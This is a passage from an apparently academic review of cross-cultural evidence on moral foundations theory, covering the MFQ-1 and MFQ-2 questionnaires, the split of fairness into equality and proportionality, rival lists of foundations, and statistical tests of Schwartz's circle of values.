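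Sorting 30 societies into two groups also makes the test easier to pass. For example, the loyalty and authority factors might correlate at 0.7 in eight of ten equally large non-WEIRD countries, and at 1 in the other two, where they are indistinguishable. If the countries were otherwise alike, a model of the pooled answers would put the correlation at about 0.76. The software would report no problem, and the pooled result would not show that the theory fails in two countries.

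Pooling can also create correlations that don't exist within any country. Suppose care and purity are unrelated within each of two countries, but people in one country score a standard deviation higher on both, on average. In a pooled sample with equal numbers from each country, care and purity would correlate at 0.2. Iurino and Saucier standardized the answers within each country to prevent this.

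Larger groups also make estimates more stable. The non-WEIRD group had 1,997 people and the WEIRD group 4,971, compared with a few hundred per country in the Survey of World Views. Americans probably dominated the WEIRD group, because about 39% of all participants in Many Labs 2 were in the United States. Atari and colleagues object to the division because "non-WEIRD" covers countries that have little in common. They would rather place societies along a continuum of cultural distance.

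The country-by-country test is more relevant to a claim about people everywhere, but it mixed two question formats and had too few items to separate them. The result from 30 societies makes it less likely that the five concerns are purely an artefact of sampling YourMorals.org visitors, but it cannot show that people in any particular non-Western country distinguish all five.

Doğruyol and colleagues found that the loadings differed between their two groups, so neither team established metric invariance. The two teams disagree only about whether the same five factors appear at all.

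### Studies of single populations

PsyPost reported that a team of psychologists at Georgia State University, led by Don Davis and Kenneth Rice, concluded that moral foundations theory did not replicate well among Black Americans. The five-factor model fitted poorly. When the team tested each foundation separately, the loadings were equal for Black and White respondents, but the intercepts differed.

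Testing one foundation at a time cannot show whether the five are distinct, so the equal loadings are only a modest success. They do allow the team to compare correlations between groups, and conservatism was less strongly correlated with authority and purity among Black respondents. A second sample of 490 people, with a better measure of conservatism, showed the same difference. Translation is unlikely to explain it, since the comparison was between Americans.

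Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020), in *Foundations of morality in Iran*, compared Iranian and American answers to the questionnaire and found no invariance, even at the configural level. Some items were hard to translate, including one about calling acts wrong because they are "unnatural".

The Iranian study also mapped the relations among items and foundations as a network. In the American network, care and fairness formed one cluster and loyalty, authority and purity formed another, with no links between them. The Iranian network was more densely connected. Even the boundary between the individualizing and binding groups, which critics of the five-factor model often suggest using instead, looks less clear in Iran than in the United States.

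British responses instead suggested a few broad attitudes. Harper and Rhodes (2021) tested the five-factor model on two samples totalling 750 people, and it failed. They then added nine items for liberty, which moral foundations theorists had proposed as a sixth foundation. A six-factor model also failed, and three factors described the answers better: traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Atari and colleagues report that Akhtar and colleagues (2023) studied young Muslim adults in Punjab, Pakistan, and concluded that the MFQ-1 could not reliably measure the five foundations there.

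These studies do not agree on what should replace the five-factor model. Compassion and traditionalism resemble the individualizing and binding groups, which fits the British results but fits the Iranian ones less well. Some of the variation in results probably comes from the questionnaire items. Atari and colleagues note that the scales often fall below .70 on internal consistency, a measure of how closely the items on a scale are related. The care and fairness scales score especially low in most less-WEIRD populations, although these are the foundations one might most expect to find everywhere. If the care items barely correlate with one another in a country, no method could recover a care factor from them, whatever people there think about cruelty.

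### What it took to make a model fit

Zakharin and Bates tried to find a model that did fit the 30 items. They recruited 2,271 people in the UK, kept the 2,039 who passed two attention checks, built the model on half of their answers and tested it on the other half. The standard five-factor model had a CFI of .724, barely better than the .699 of a two-factor model.

They then added factors in stages. They began with one factor for each question format, and followed these with factors for individualizing and binding concerns. The remaining misfit pointed to two extra foundations:

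- Purity divided in two. "Purity" kept the items about disgusting and unnatural acts. "Sanctity" took the items about God's approval and chastity, along with an authority item about the different roles of men and women.
- Loyalty also divided in two. "Loyalty to clan" covered family and close groups, while "loyalty to country" covered patriotism and a soldier's duty to obey orders.

The remaining authority items were mostly about hierarchy. Care and fairness kept all their original items, which is the study's most favorable result for the theory.

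The fit was still inadequate, so Zakharin and Bates added a factor that could raise the answers to some items while lowering others. This factor turned out to run from the political left to the political right, and they called it moral "tilt". People at one end worried about inequality and vulnerable people, while those at the other stressed respect for authority and pride in their country's history. Finally, they added a general factor that raised the answers to every item. It might reflect how much people care about morality of any kind, or just a habit of agreeing, and the MFQ-1 has no reverse-worded items that could distinguish the two.

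With everything included, the CFI reached .963 in the half of the British data they used to build the model and .956 in the other half. They also tested the sequence in four existing datasets without changing it. The table gives the CFI at each stage for the largest of these, 7,130 mostly Western visitors to YourMorals.org, and for 452 Chinese students.

| Model | YourMorals.org visitors | Chinese students |
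|---|---|---|
| Five foundations | .813 | .607 |
| Adding question formats | .877 | .794 |
| Adding individualizing and binding factors | .913 | .835 |
| Adding two foundations | .931 | .871 |
| Adding political tilt | .955 | .911 |
| Adding the general factor | .971 | .932 |

The same additions helped in the same order in both samples, which is reassuring. But the main result, seven foundations, rests on one of the smaller steps. Accounting for question format improved fit the most, especially in China, where it raised the CFI by .187. Each step also builds on the earlier ones, so the sequence cannot show how well the original five foundations would have fit with the tilt and general factors added.

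Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Measuring Morality*, on a far larger scale, that question format matters. Across five samples with 464,229 people, the model fit much better once they treated the relevance and agreement items as two kinds of question.

A more flexible model also fits data more easily. The standard five-factor model estimates 100 quantities, and Zakharin and Bates's final model estimates 232. In the Chinese sample, the final model estimates one quantity for every two people, and its CFI still missed the cutoff. The lower fit there could come from culture, translation or the makeup of the sample, which was 79% female. One sample of Chinese students is also weak evidence that the seven foundations are universal.

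The tilt factor complicates any claim about innate structure. In the West, parties and media help group opinions into left and right, and someone who adopts one side's opinions may answer many moral items accordingly. Zakharin and Bates cite an experiment by Ciuk, who added cues about parties and other groups to the items and found that people's answers shifted with their partisan loyalties. They also cite a meta-analysis in which the foundations were almost unrelated to political orientation in Black samples. Some correlations that researchers interpret as relations among foundations may therefore reflect local politics.

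### Can a bad questionnaire refute the theory?

Defenders of the theory can blame these results on the questionnaire. Haidt did so on The Righteous Mind in response to Kevin Smith and colleagues, who had reported from a study of Australian twins that moral foundations were neither stable over time nor heritable. Haidt argued that their early measure, which had only two items per foundation, was so poor that they had essentially measured nothing at that point. Atari and colleagues are more cautious about the cross-cultural failures, saying it is unclear whether the fault lies with the theory or with a questionnaire that researchers had built without input from multiple cultures.

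The defence is reasonable up to a point. A theory predicts questionnaire answers only on the assumption that the items measure what they were meant to measure, so when a prediction fails, either the theory or that assumption could be wrong. But if the MFQ-1 is too poor to count as evidence against five foundations, the MFQ-1 results that support them must be set aside too. These include the original factor analysis and Graham and colleagues' comparison of Eastern and Western respondents, which used data from the same website.

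These explanations for the poor fit can also be tested, because each implies that the model should fit well once the problem is removed. If translation were the main problem, five factors should appear clearly among English speakers, but the standard model failed in the United States and the revised one failed in Canada and England. If the short form were the problem, the model should fit the full 30 items well, but the CFIs in the first table range from .607 to .876. Modelling the question formats improves the fit a lot, but in Zakharin and Bates's British sample it raised the CFI only to .839, and the best result they cite for such a model is .910, also from the UK.

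So the known faults of the MFQ-1 explain part of the misfit, but a good deal remains unexplained. The rest could come from faults that nobody has isolated, such as badly chosen items, or from foundations that people don't distinguish from one another.

Factor analysis groups traits that vary together across people, so it can merge traits that are distinct. People with long left arms also have long right arms, so a factor analysis of body measurements would find a single "arm length" factor even though the two arms are separate. Loyalty and authority could likewise be separate psychological mechanisms that strict upbringings strengthen together. Merged factors are evidence against separate foundations, but they don't rule them out.

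A fair test therefore also needs other methods. Landy and Bartels (2018) mapped moral violations by asking people how likely someone was to behave in various ways, given what that person had already done. If people understand loyalty and authority as separate domains, they should think a traitor is more likely to betray again than to disobey.

*Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?* reports that people typically judged purity violations that posed no health risk to be only slightly immoral, if immoral at all. They also rated violations of autonomy, the domain of harm and rights, as more disgusting and more tainting to the soul than the purity violations. Moral foundations theory ties purity to disgust, so this result would be a problem for the theory even if every factor analysis had supported the five-factor model.

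The evidence needed to refute the theory depends on which claim is being tested. The basic claim, that morality has more than one foundation, would be doubtful if a single factor accounted for people's answers and other methods also found no separate domains. None of the studies here comes close to showing that. The specific list of five foundations is much easier to challenge. If carefully built questionnaires kept failing to separate two foundations in many societies, and people also treated violations of the two as interchangeable, the theorists would have good reason to merge them. If they blamed the questionnaire every time, no evidence could count against the list.

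The inheritance explanation of why language models resemble one another depends on a pattern that shows in what people say and write, so the survival of moral foundations theory would not be enough to support it. The MFQ-1 evidence supports a broad contrast between concern for individuals and concern for groups better than it supports five separate foundations, at least in Western samples. The Iranian results give reason to doubt that even this contrast takes the same form everywhere.

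Atari and colleagues responded by changing the questionnaire and the list of foundations at the same time. For the new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, they dropped the relevance items, wrote new items with respondents from several countries, and split fairness into two foundations. If the MFQ-2 fits better, the improvement could come from the changes to the items, the revised list of foundations, or both.

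## The revision into six moral foundations

Some people think fairness means everyone gets the same, while others think it means those who contribute more get more. The MFQ-1 covered both ideas with one fairness scale. Atari and colleagues concluded that these ideas are separate moral foundations and named them equality and proportionality.

### Why fairness became two foundations

Critics had complained that moral foundations theory neglected equality and ignored people who want to reduce inequality even at their own group's expense. Meindl and colleagues (2019) had also analysed a wide range of justice motives and views on redistribution, and found that beliefs about equality were separable from beliefs about proportionality, though the theory had combined the two under fairness.

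A person can value both equality and proportionality. Someone may want hard workers to earn more and still want the gap between rich and poor to shrink, so a low score on one scale need not mean a high score on the other. Psychologists used to call proportionality "equity", but Atari and colleagues avoided the word because many people now use it to mean equal outcomes.

They also checked both candidate foundations against the theory's five criteria. People apply both to third parties and react quickly when someone violates them. Both are widespread across cultures and appear in young children. Other primates show something like them "to some extent", and evolutionary models suggest that both can be stable strategies for cooperation. They kept the other four foundations.

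| Foundation | What the intuitions are about | Example item from the MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding emotional and physical harm to others | "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue." |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." |
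| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's group and competing with others | "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon." |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authorities and traditions | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." |
| Purity | Avoiding contamination of body and spirit | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." |

The definition of equality covers more than the scale measures. All six equality items are about equal money, resources or rewards, and none is about equal treatment. A person who thinks courts should treat everyone alike but does not object to large differences in income would score low.

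The MFQ-2 also replaced much of what the old fairness scale measured, rather than simply splitting that scale in two. Atari and colleagues gave both questionnaires to 1,410 people, mostly Americans. Scores on the old fairness scale correlated at .33 with the new equality scale and .20 with proportionality, but at .45 with the new care scale. Once the team controlled for the other MFQ-1 scores, old fairness was most closely related to equality, though still not strongly (.29).

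### From 116 items to 36

The team wrote an entirely new set of items and reduced it in four rounds.

| Date | Respondents | Items tested | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | United States (494), India (346) | 116 | 90 |
| September 2020 | United States (491), India (380), Iran (100) | 90 | 71 |
| January 2021 | United States (515), Ecuador (517), China (517) | 71 | 49, plus one new item |
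| May 2021 | 19 further nations (3,902) | 50 | 36 |

The revised questionnaire omits the relevance questions, which had lowered the internal consistency of the MFQ-1 scales. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from "does not describe me at all" to "describes me extremely well". Many of the new statements mention feelings, such as being upset or happy, because the theory holds that moral judgments begin as quick emotional reactions.

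Atari and colleagues chose Iran for the second round because the MFQ-1 had performed especially poorly there. They planned to survey 200 Iranians but stopped at 100 because economic sanctions kept them from paying participants for a long survey. The third round used national samples that matched each population in age, gender and education. For the last round, they recruited about 205 people in each country, including Argentina, Japan, Nigeria, Russia and Saudi Arabia. A later study added Canadians, bringing the project to 25 populations.

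The 19-nation sample is a much better basis for a questionnaire than visitors to an American website. But everyone in it was literate and online, and Japan was the only country from South or East Asia. The project included no small-scale societies, although moral foundations theorists say that evidence from hunter-gatherers should carry extra weight.

In each round, the team removed items that nearly everyone endorsed or rejected, items that repeated one another, and items that were only weakly related to the rest of their scale. To find the weakly related items, they mostly ran a separate factor analysis for each foundation, set to extract one factor. This is a sensible way to improve six scales, but it can't show that six is the right number, because analyzing the loyalty items separately, for example, already assumes that loyalty is a foundation.

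Analyses of all the items together left the number of foundations less certain. In the second round, Atari and colleagues used parallel analysis, which compares the data with random data to estimate how many factors are worth keeping. Depending on the settings, the estimate was five, six or seven, and they chose six. In the third round, they mapped the relations among items as a network. The loyalty and authority items formed a single cluster, but the researchers kept the two foundations separate.

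The loyalty items also changed during the revision. The initial 116 items included several about standing by family and friends. In the second round, three of the family items loaded most strongly on the same factor as obedience to parents and respect for elders. None of the items about family or friends reached the final questionnaire, which has three loyalty items about one's country, two about one's community and one about a sports team.

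### How well six factors fit

Atari and colleagues first fitted an exploratory structural equation model, in which items can load on several factors, to the combined answers from all 19 nations. It fitted very well (CFI = .979, RMSEA = .024, SRMR = .023). However, they had used the same answers to cut the questionnaire from 50 items to 36, partly because the dropped items loaded on more than one factor. The final 36 items therefore fit better than they would with new respondents, though probably only slightly, since the CFI was already .958 with all 50 items.

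The loadings show what the factors consist of:

- The two items about chastity and virginity define purity, with loadings of .84 and .79. Three of the other four purity items, about treating the body as a temple, natural medicines and foul language, load below .30.
- The three items about one's country dominate loyalty, with loadings between .70 and .83. The other three are between .10 and .37.
- Four items load more strongly on authority than on their own foundation. Two are loyalty items, one is a purity item and one is a proportionality item about recognizing people's merits.

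So the purity factor is largely about sexual restraint, and the loyalty factor is largely about patriotism. Both are narrower than the foundations they are supposed to measure.

The stricter test was a multigroup confirmatory model of the 19 nations, which had a CFI of .896, an RMSEA of .052 and an SRMR of .070. Atari and colleagues write that the model fitted well and call this strong evidence of configural invariance, meaning that the same six factors appeared in every country. The RMSEA and SRMR support that reading, but the CFI is below the usual cutoff of .95 and just below the .90 that their supplement gives as the minimum for acceptable fit.

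Atari and colleagues also fitted the model in each country separately, adding 21 correlations between the errors of items from the same foundation. They chose these correlations by looking at where the model misfitted the combined data. Even with these additions, the average CFI across countries was .89, though some of the misfit may come from small samples, since each country had 205 people answering 36 items. Six factors seem to fit the MFQ-2 moderately well in these countries, and better than five factors fit the MFQ-1, where CFIs were mostly between .6 and .85.

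Atari and colleagues then used the alignment method to check how many loadings and intercepts differed between countries.

| Foundation | Loadings that differed | Intercepts that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0% | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 0% | 11.4% |
| Authority | 0% | 16.7% |
| Equality | 0% | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 0% | 24.6% |
| Purity | 2.6% | 39.5% |

Almost no loadings differed between countries, which is the best result here. It suggests that items relate to their foundations in much the same way in each country, although samples of about 205 would miss small differences. This supports comparing countries on how the foundations relate to one another, but it doesn't support the choice of factors.

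The intercepts matter for comparing averages. Atari and colleagues applied the 25% rule of thumb to the intercepts and concluded that countries can be compared on every foundation except purity. Each foundation has 114 intercepts (six items in 19 countries). Loyalty only just passed, as 28 of its intercepts differed and one more would have put it over the limit.

The team attributes the problem with purity mostly to Argentina and Chile, but those two countries account for only ten of the 45 differing intercepts. Because the problem extends beyond those two countries, it is hard to interpret one of the largest gaps in the data, between average purity scores of 4.19 in Egypt and 2.51 in Ireland on the five-point scale. Differences in how people read the items probably don't explain the whole gap, but nobody can say how much of it they explain.

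The data supported splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. If people had a single concern with fairness, those who scored high on equality should also have scored high on proportionality, but the average correlation across the 19 nations was only .21. It ranged from −.04 in Belgium, where the two scores were essentially unrelated, to .47 in the United Arab Emirates, which is still lower than expected if both scales measured the same thing.

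Atari and colleagues suggest that equality and proportionality are more independent in more WEIRD countries, but the correlation is .40 with a standard error of .32, so it could easily be due to chance. Politics may also help make the two scores more independent. Left-leaning respondents tended to score higher on equality and right-leaning ones on proportionality, and some of the items are about equal incomes and merit pay, which left and right tend to disagree about.

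The same evidence supports the distinction between loyalty and authority much less. Among the 1,410 people who took both questionnaires, the new loyalty scale correlated at .70 with the old loyalty scale and .67 with the old authority scale. In one part of that study, participants said how important loyalty, national security and family security were to them as guiding values. The authority scale predicted their answers slightly better (.58) than the loyalty scale (.50).

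The MFQ-2 predicts other measures better than the MFQ-1. Across 30 scores for things such as empathy, religiosity and political views, it explained an average of 37% of the variance, compared with 30% for the MFQ-1. It still predicted them better when Atari and colleagues left out proportionality, so at least some of the improvement must come from better items rather than from adding a sixth foundation.

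### The individualizing and binding groups

The theory's two broader groups of foundations had looked more secure than its troubled five-factor model. Atari and colleagues tested this grouping by treating the six foundation scores in each country as a network, in which two foundations are linked if their scores remain related after accounting for the other four. An algorithm then identified clusters, which are sets of foundations more strongly linked to one another than to the rest. If the theory's grouping were universal, the algorithm should find the same two clusters in every country.

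In the United States, the foundations split into an individualizing group and a binding group. In MFQ-1 data from 262,629 Americans, care and fairness clustered together and had almost no connection to loyalty, authority and purity. The MFQ-2, which divides fairness into equality and proportionality, gave a similar result for 515 Americans, except that equality grouped with care while proportionality joined loyalty, authority and purity.

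In 16 of the 19 other nations, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Only Ireland, New Zealand and Peru had two. Ireland and New Zealand matched the American pattern, but in Peru equality clustered with purity, and care with the other three foundations, which does not fit the division into individualizing and binding concerns. Even in these three countries the two clusters were moderately related, so the team found no country with the near-complete separation seen in the American MFQ-1 data.

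Atari and colleagues describe the separation into two isolated groups as a WEIRD phenomenon, but their results suggest something narrower. France, Belgium and Switzerland are Western, rich and democratic, and each had a single cluster. Only the United States, Ireland and New Zealand showed the separation. A shared language can't be the whole reason, because Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans also answered in English and did not show it. Three countries are too few to say what the reason is.

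A single cluster means that the algorithm found no clear dividing line among the six foundations. People can still treat the foundations as distinct, and equality and proportionality were only weakly correlated in most of these countries. A habit of giving high ratings could also make all the scores correlate, since a high rating on any MFQ-2 item means more concern with its foundation.

The most central foundation in the network also varied by country. Authority had the strongest links to the other foundations in 14 countries, loyalty in three (Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia), equality in Belgium and proportionality in Morocco. Authority's prominence may partly come from the questionnaire, because four items from other scales loaded mainly on the authority factor. Care tended to be more central in countries culturally further from the United States, such as Nigeria and Kenya.

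This removes the most promising fallback for the inheritance explanation. The contrast between concern for individuals and concern for groups appears in so few of the countries tested that it can't be the pattern that writers everywhere put into their texts.

### Tests by other teams

Zakharin and Bates tested the MFQ-2 in the UK and the United States in 2023. Wild, Fobi and Möhring interpret the result in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* as support for the six foundations, but with loyalty split into group and nation components, as in Zakharin and Bates's model of the MFQ-1. The split is consistent with the 19-nation data, where the loadings of the items about one's country differed from the rest. Zakharin and Bates also had to include the individualizing and binding groups to get a good fit, though they said this might be specific to WEIRD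 cultures.

The first independent test outside such cultures came from Türkiye in 2024. A Turkish team recruited 1,892 people and analyzed 1,099, whose age and gender mix roughly matched that of the national population. Most of the others had not finished the MFQ-2. The team also removed 118 people with statistically unusual combinations of answers. It had planned this in advance, but removing such people can make any factor model look better.

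The six-factor model had a CFI of .990 and an RMSEA of .030 when items could load on more than one factor. When each item could load only on its own factor, the RMSEA rose to .073. Five items, including three authority items, loaded more strongly on another foundation than on their own.

The Turkish researchers then tried to sort the foundations into individualizing and binding groups, with proportionality in one group, in the other, and in neither. The estimated correlations between the two groups ran from .87 to 1.30, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. A single broad factor did just as well and accounted for 73% of the variance in the six foundation scores. When the researchers sorted respondents into types, they found two, one high on all six foundations and the other low on all six.

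In Ghana, Wild and colleagues re-analysed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers at one university, who had completed the MFQ-2 on paper and in English in 2022. They compared four models:

| Model | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six correlated factors | .980 | .043 | .052 |
| Six factors grouped as individualizing and binding | .978 | .044 | .053 |
| Two factors | .958 | .060 | .063 |
| One factor | .956 | .062 | .064 |

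The six-factor model fits best, and it fits well by the usual cutoffs. But a model with one factor for all 36 items also meets the CFI and SRMR cutoffs and misses the RMSEA cutoff by only .002. The Ghanaian and Turkish analyses used an estimation method for ordered answer categories, which tends to give higher CFIs. So a CFI of .98 in Ghana and .896 in the 19 nations doesn't show that the six foundations are clearer in Ghana.

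In the Ghanaian data, the individualizing and binding groups correlated at .97, so they were almost indistinguishable. Five of the six foundations had loadings above .90 on their group. Multiplying these figures gives an implied correlation of about .8 or more between any two of the five. Equality loaded at only .41, so its implied correlations with the other five are around .4.

These students separated equality from the other foundations but distinguished only slightly among the rest. The purity scale was also unreliable, with an internal consistency of .58. Wild and colleagues suggest that some items may mean something different in Ghana, or that Ghanaian morality has principles that the questionnaire leaves out. Students at one university are also a poor basis for conclusions about Ghana as a whole.

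Across these tests, factor models with six foundations have usually fit the data better than models with fewer. Other teams have replicated this result in Türkiye and Ghana, while the short form of the MFQ-1 performed less well in most places. The higher-order groups have fit poorly outside the UK and the United States.

### A rival list: morality as cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation starts instead from the recurring problems of living together, such as how to share a disputed resource or keep a partner from cheating. Game theory describes what would solve these problems, and according to Curry, morality is the set of solutions that evolution and culture have produced. He lists seven: helping family, loyalty to one's group, reciprocity, bravery, deference, fair division and respect for property. He leaves out care as a separate item because helping relatives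 and group members already covers it, and purity because it has no direct connection to cooperation.

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory on anthropologists' written records of 60 societies. They looked for passages that judged any of the seven kinds of behaviour. The judgments were consistently favourable and came from all regions of the world.

This evidence has an advantage over questionnaires because it covers societies that no online panel reaches. It shows that people in many places approve of bravery and of returning favours, but not that they treat the two as separate kinds of moral concern, or that morality contains nothing else. Atari and colleagues object in particular to the omission of purity, because it was the foundation that people in less WEIRD countries endorsed much more strongly than people elsewhere did.

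The Turkish team gave their respondents both the MFQ-2 and Curry's questionnaire. Curry's seven factors fitted the answers extremely well (CFI = .997), as did the factors of the MFQ-2. The MFQ-2 was better at predicting answers to other questionnaires, such as those on religiosity and political orientation. It explained 12% of the variance on average, compared with 5% for Curry's.

The order reversed when money was involved. In one game, players decided how much to put into a common pool, which the researchers would double and divide equally. In another, they decided how much of a sum to give to someone else. The total score on Curry's questionnaire correlated at .22 with contributions to the pool and .15 with giving. The total MFQ-2 score correlated at .06 with contributions.

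Even .22 is a weak relation, and the researchers paid out the results of the games for only two randomly chosen players and their partners. The questionnaires also differed in format, since the team used only the relevance items from Curry's. Games about cooperation favor a theory of morality as cooperation, and might reveal little about purity or authority. The comparison does not establish which theory is right, but it shows that a good fit is weak evidence for either one, because two lists with different numbers of foundations both fit well.

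### How many foundations are there?

Moral foundations theorists proposed four foundations and a candidate fifth in 2004, then five, and then six. They moved to six after the five-factor model had failed in many countries. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the number depends on which questionnaire psychologists use.

Atari and colleagues reply that the theory never had a fixed number of foundations. Its founders have always insisted only on pluralism, the view that morality is more than one thing. In 2013, borrowing a line from Isaiah Berlin, they wrote that there might be 74 foundations, or 122, or 27, or only five, "but certainly more than one". In 2011, they had compared the five foundations to continents on a first map and said that one might turn out to be two, like Europe and Asia. They suggested fairness as a candidate because they did not know whether one foundation lay behind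 both equal opportunities and equal outcomes.

This is a good defence of the split, because the theorists had identified the weak point in advance, other researchers had found evidence for the distinction, and the low correlations then appeared in 19 nations that were not part of the earlier rounds. The split looks more like ordinary scientific refinement than an attempt to rescue the theory. Atari and colleagues also list liberty, honour, honesty, ownership and efficiency as candidate foundations, but leave them out for now for lack of measures that work across cultures.

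Low correlation is a weaker argument for having six foundations in total, because if it is a reason to split a foundation, high correlation should be a reason to merge two. Loyalty and authority formed a single cluster of items in the third round, and their scales have very similar relations to other measures, yet the theorists have so far only added foundations. Loyalty and authority could still be separate mechanisms, but showing that would take evidence from outside these questionnaires.

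Schwartz can choose the number of values for convenience, but moral foundations theorists can't do the same with foundations because they trace each one to a separate problem in human evolution. There should therefore be a definite number of foundations, even if nobody knows it yet. If the number was always open to revision, the current list is only a working hypothesis.

The evidence supports some of the distinctions between the foundations on that list better than others. The clearest is between equality, in the narrow sense of equal incomes and shares, and the other foundations. It held in the 19 nations, and in Ghana it was nearly the only clear distinction. The distinction between loyalty and authority is doubtful, and loyalty to one's country may be separate from loyalty to smaller groups. So far, the count of six mainly reflects the MFQ-2, because researchers who used other items,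 or set another threshold for what counts as distinct, could defend five or seven foundations from much the same answers.

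## Tests of the order of values around the Schwartz circle

If values form a circle, the correlation between two of them should depend on how far apart they lie on it. People who rate power highly should tend to rate its neighbour achievement highly too, and the tendency should weaken and then reverse further round the circle. In the ideal case the correlation follows a cosine curve:

$$r = a + b \cdot \cos\theta$$

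Here *θ* is the angle between the two values, *a* is the average correlation around the circle, and *b* is how strongly correlations depend on the angle. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5, values at the same point correlate at 0.5, values 90 degrees apart at 0, and opposite values at −0.5.

Response habits mostly affect *a*. If some respondents rate every value high and others rate every value low, all the correlations rise together. With *a* at 0.3, the same three correlations become 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2. If *a* is larger than *b*, even opposite values correlate positively, although the order around the circle stays the same. Since these correlations compare people with one another, they are only indirect evidence of conflict within a single person.

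The cosine formula describes a stricter circle than Schwartz's theory requires. In a looser version, correlations must still fall as the distance around the circle grows, but by any amount at each step. Louis Guttman, who introduced the circular pattern of correlations in 1954, also distinguished circles with equal gaps between neighbours from "quasi-circumplexes", where the gaps can differ. Schwartz never claimed that his ten values are evenly spaced, so a fair test of his theory should use the quasi-circumplex.

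### Maps from 44 countries

Schwartz reported in 1992 that two basic dimensions organized people's values in 20 countries. In the average map from that project, drawn from 36 samples, all ten values have their own regions, in the order the theory predicts. However, Schwartz had not expected tradition to lie outside conformity, further from the centre in the same direction, and he changed the theory when it did. Averaging also removes whatever is peculiar to one country, so the average map could match the theory even if few countries did.

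Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, gives the results country by country. By then he had SVS ratings from 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries, mostly schoolteachers and university students. He mapped the 56 single values separately for each sample and looked for ten regions, one for each broad value. A region counted if the theory linked at least 70% of the single values in it to that broad value.

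| What the map had to show | Share of the 97 samples |
|---|---|
| Openness to change opposite conservation | 99% |
| Self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence | 97% |
| Each of the ten values in its own region or sharing one with a neighbour | 84% |
| Ten separate regions | 29% |
| All ten values in exactly the predicted order | 10% |

Schwartz measured how far the other samples were from the predicted order by counting "moves", the swaps of neighbouring values needed to restore it. The median was 1.7 moves. The samples of Spanish and Brazilian students needed none, while those of teachers in Mexico and students in India needed 6.5, and that of teachers in Taiwan needed seven. Samples from Europe and other Western countries matched somewhat better than those from the Far East and South America, but every region had some very close matches. Samples from the same country could also differ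 a good deal. One sample of Chinese teachers needed 1.5 moves and another needed six.

Every sample except the Taiwanese teachers matched the theory significantly better than a random order would. This is a weak test, because ten values can go around a circle in 181,440 orders, and anyone who placed wealth near social power and honesty near forgiveness would match the samples better than most of them. Schwartz also found that no other arrangement matched the samples as well overall, which is more informative.

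Schwartz and his colleagues had some freedom in reading the maps, and in four samples they used a different view, taken from a three-dimensional map. But a value could still fail the test. Schwartz had included items for an eleventh value, spirituality, but left it out because it formed a region in only 42% of samples, even with relaxed criteria.

### A simpler questionnaire and stricter tests

Some of the apparent exceptions to the circle may have come from problems with the SVS rather than from a different structure of values. The PVQ was meant for groups in which the SVS had not worked. Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001), in *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values*, gave it to representative samples of 3,210 South Africans and 5,867 Italians, and to 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14. In all three groups, the relations among values resembled the theoretical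 circle.

Earlier evidence depended on people judging by eye whether maps of the values formed a circle. Schwartz and Boehnke (2004), in *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, ran the first statistical test. They specified in advance a circular pattern of correlations among the values, then measured how far the real correlations departed from it. They also compared circles with equal and unequal gaps, and models with different numbers of values. Later reviewers generally count the result as support for the theory.

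But Schwartz and Boehnke combined the correlations from 46 samples before testing them. If security were too close to benevolence in one country and too close to power in another, the errors could cancel out and leave security where the theory puts it. So their test supports the circle as a description of people on average, but doesn't show that it holds in every country. Perrinjaquet and colleagues applied similar methods to a Swiss and a French sample in 2007 and were more critical of the fit.

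Differences between countries can also arise by chance. In a sample of 200 people, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about .07. If two neighbouring values are 15 degrees apart and *b* is 0.5, their correlations with any third value differ by at most .13, and usually by less, so chance could easily reverse their order. Opposite values are much harder to confuse. We would therefore expect chance alone to produce many samples with the right oppositions and few with the exact order.

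Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues (2008), in *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures*, tried to separate chance variation in value structure from real differences between samples. They used SVS data from 38 countries, each with a sample of students and a sample of teachers. The theory described the average structure extremely well. Chance explained some of the samples' departures from that structure, but not all. Student samples matched it better than teacher samples did, and Western samples better than non-Western ones.

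The theory groups openness to change with self-transcendence as "growth" values, and conservation with self-enhancement as "protection" values. The remaining departures followed a pattern, with a weaker contrast between growth and protection values in less developed countries.

### The circle in the European Social Survey

Teachers and students are not typical of their countries, so the European Social Survey, which gives the 21-item PVQ to representative national samples every two years, was a valuable new source. Bilsky and Janik (2008), in *The structural organization of human values*, mapped the answers from the survey's first three rounds, which covered 71 samples from 32 countries.

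Mapping software can produce different maps depending on where the points start. Bilsky and Janik started every item at its theoretical position on the circle and let the software move the points from there. They argued that if several maps fit the data about equally well, a researcher testing a theory should prefer the one closest to that theory. This is a reasonable way to test whether the answers are compatible with a circle, but it is more likely to produce a circle than a random start is.

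According to the paper's tables, 42 of the 71 maps fully matched the theory. In most of the other 29, neighbouring values had merged or one lay further from the centre than the other. Only eight maps had neighbouring values in reverse order, and no map had values from opposite sides of the circle in each other's places. The Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary and Portugal departed from the theory in more than one round. In Portugal, security had swapped places with conformity and tradition in all three rounds, which is hard to attribute to chance in samples of well over 1,000 people.

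The method can greatly affect the result, as it did for Germany. Mohler, Rammstedt and Wohn reported in 2006 that the German answers from the first round departed from the circle in several ways. Bilsky and Janik found a perfect match in that round and in the next two. They note that the earlier team did not fully report its settings, so it is hard to tell which choice made the difference. Whichever it was, a single map is not strong evidence for or against the theory.

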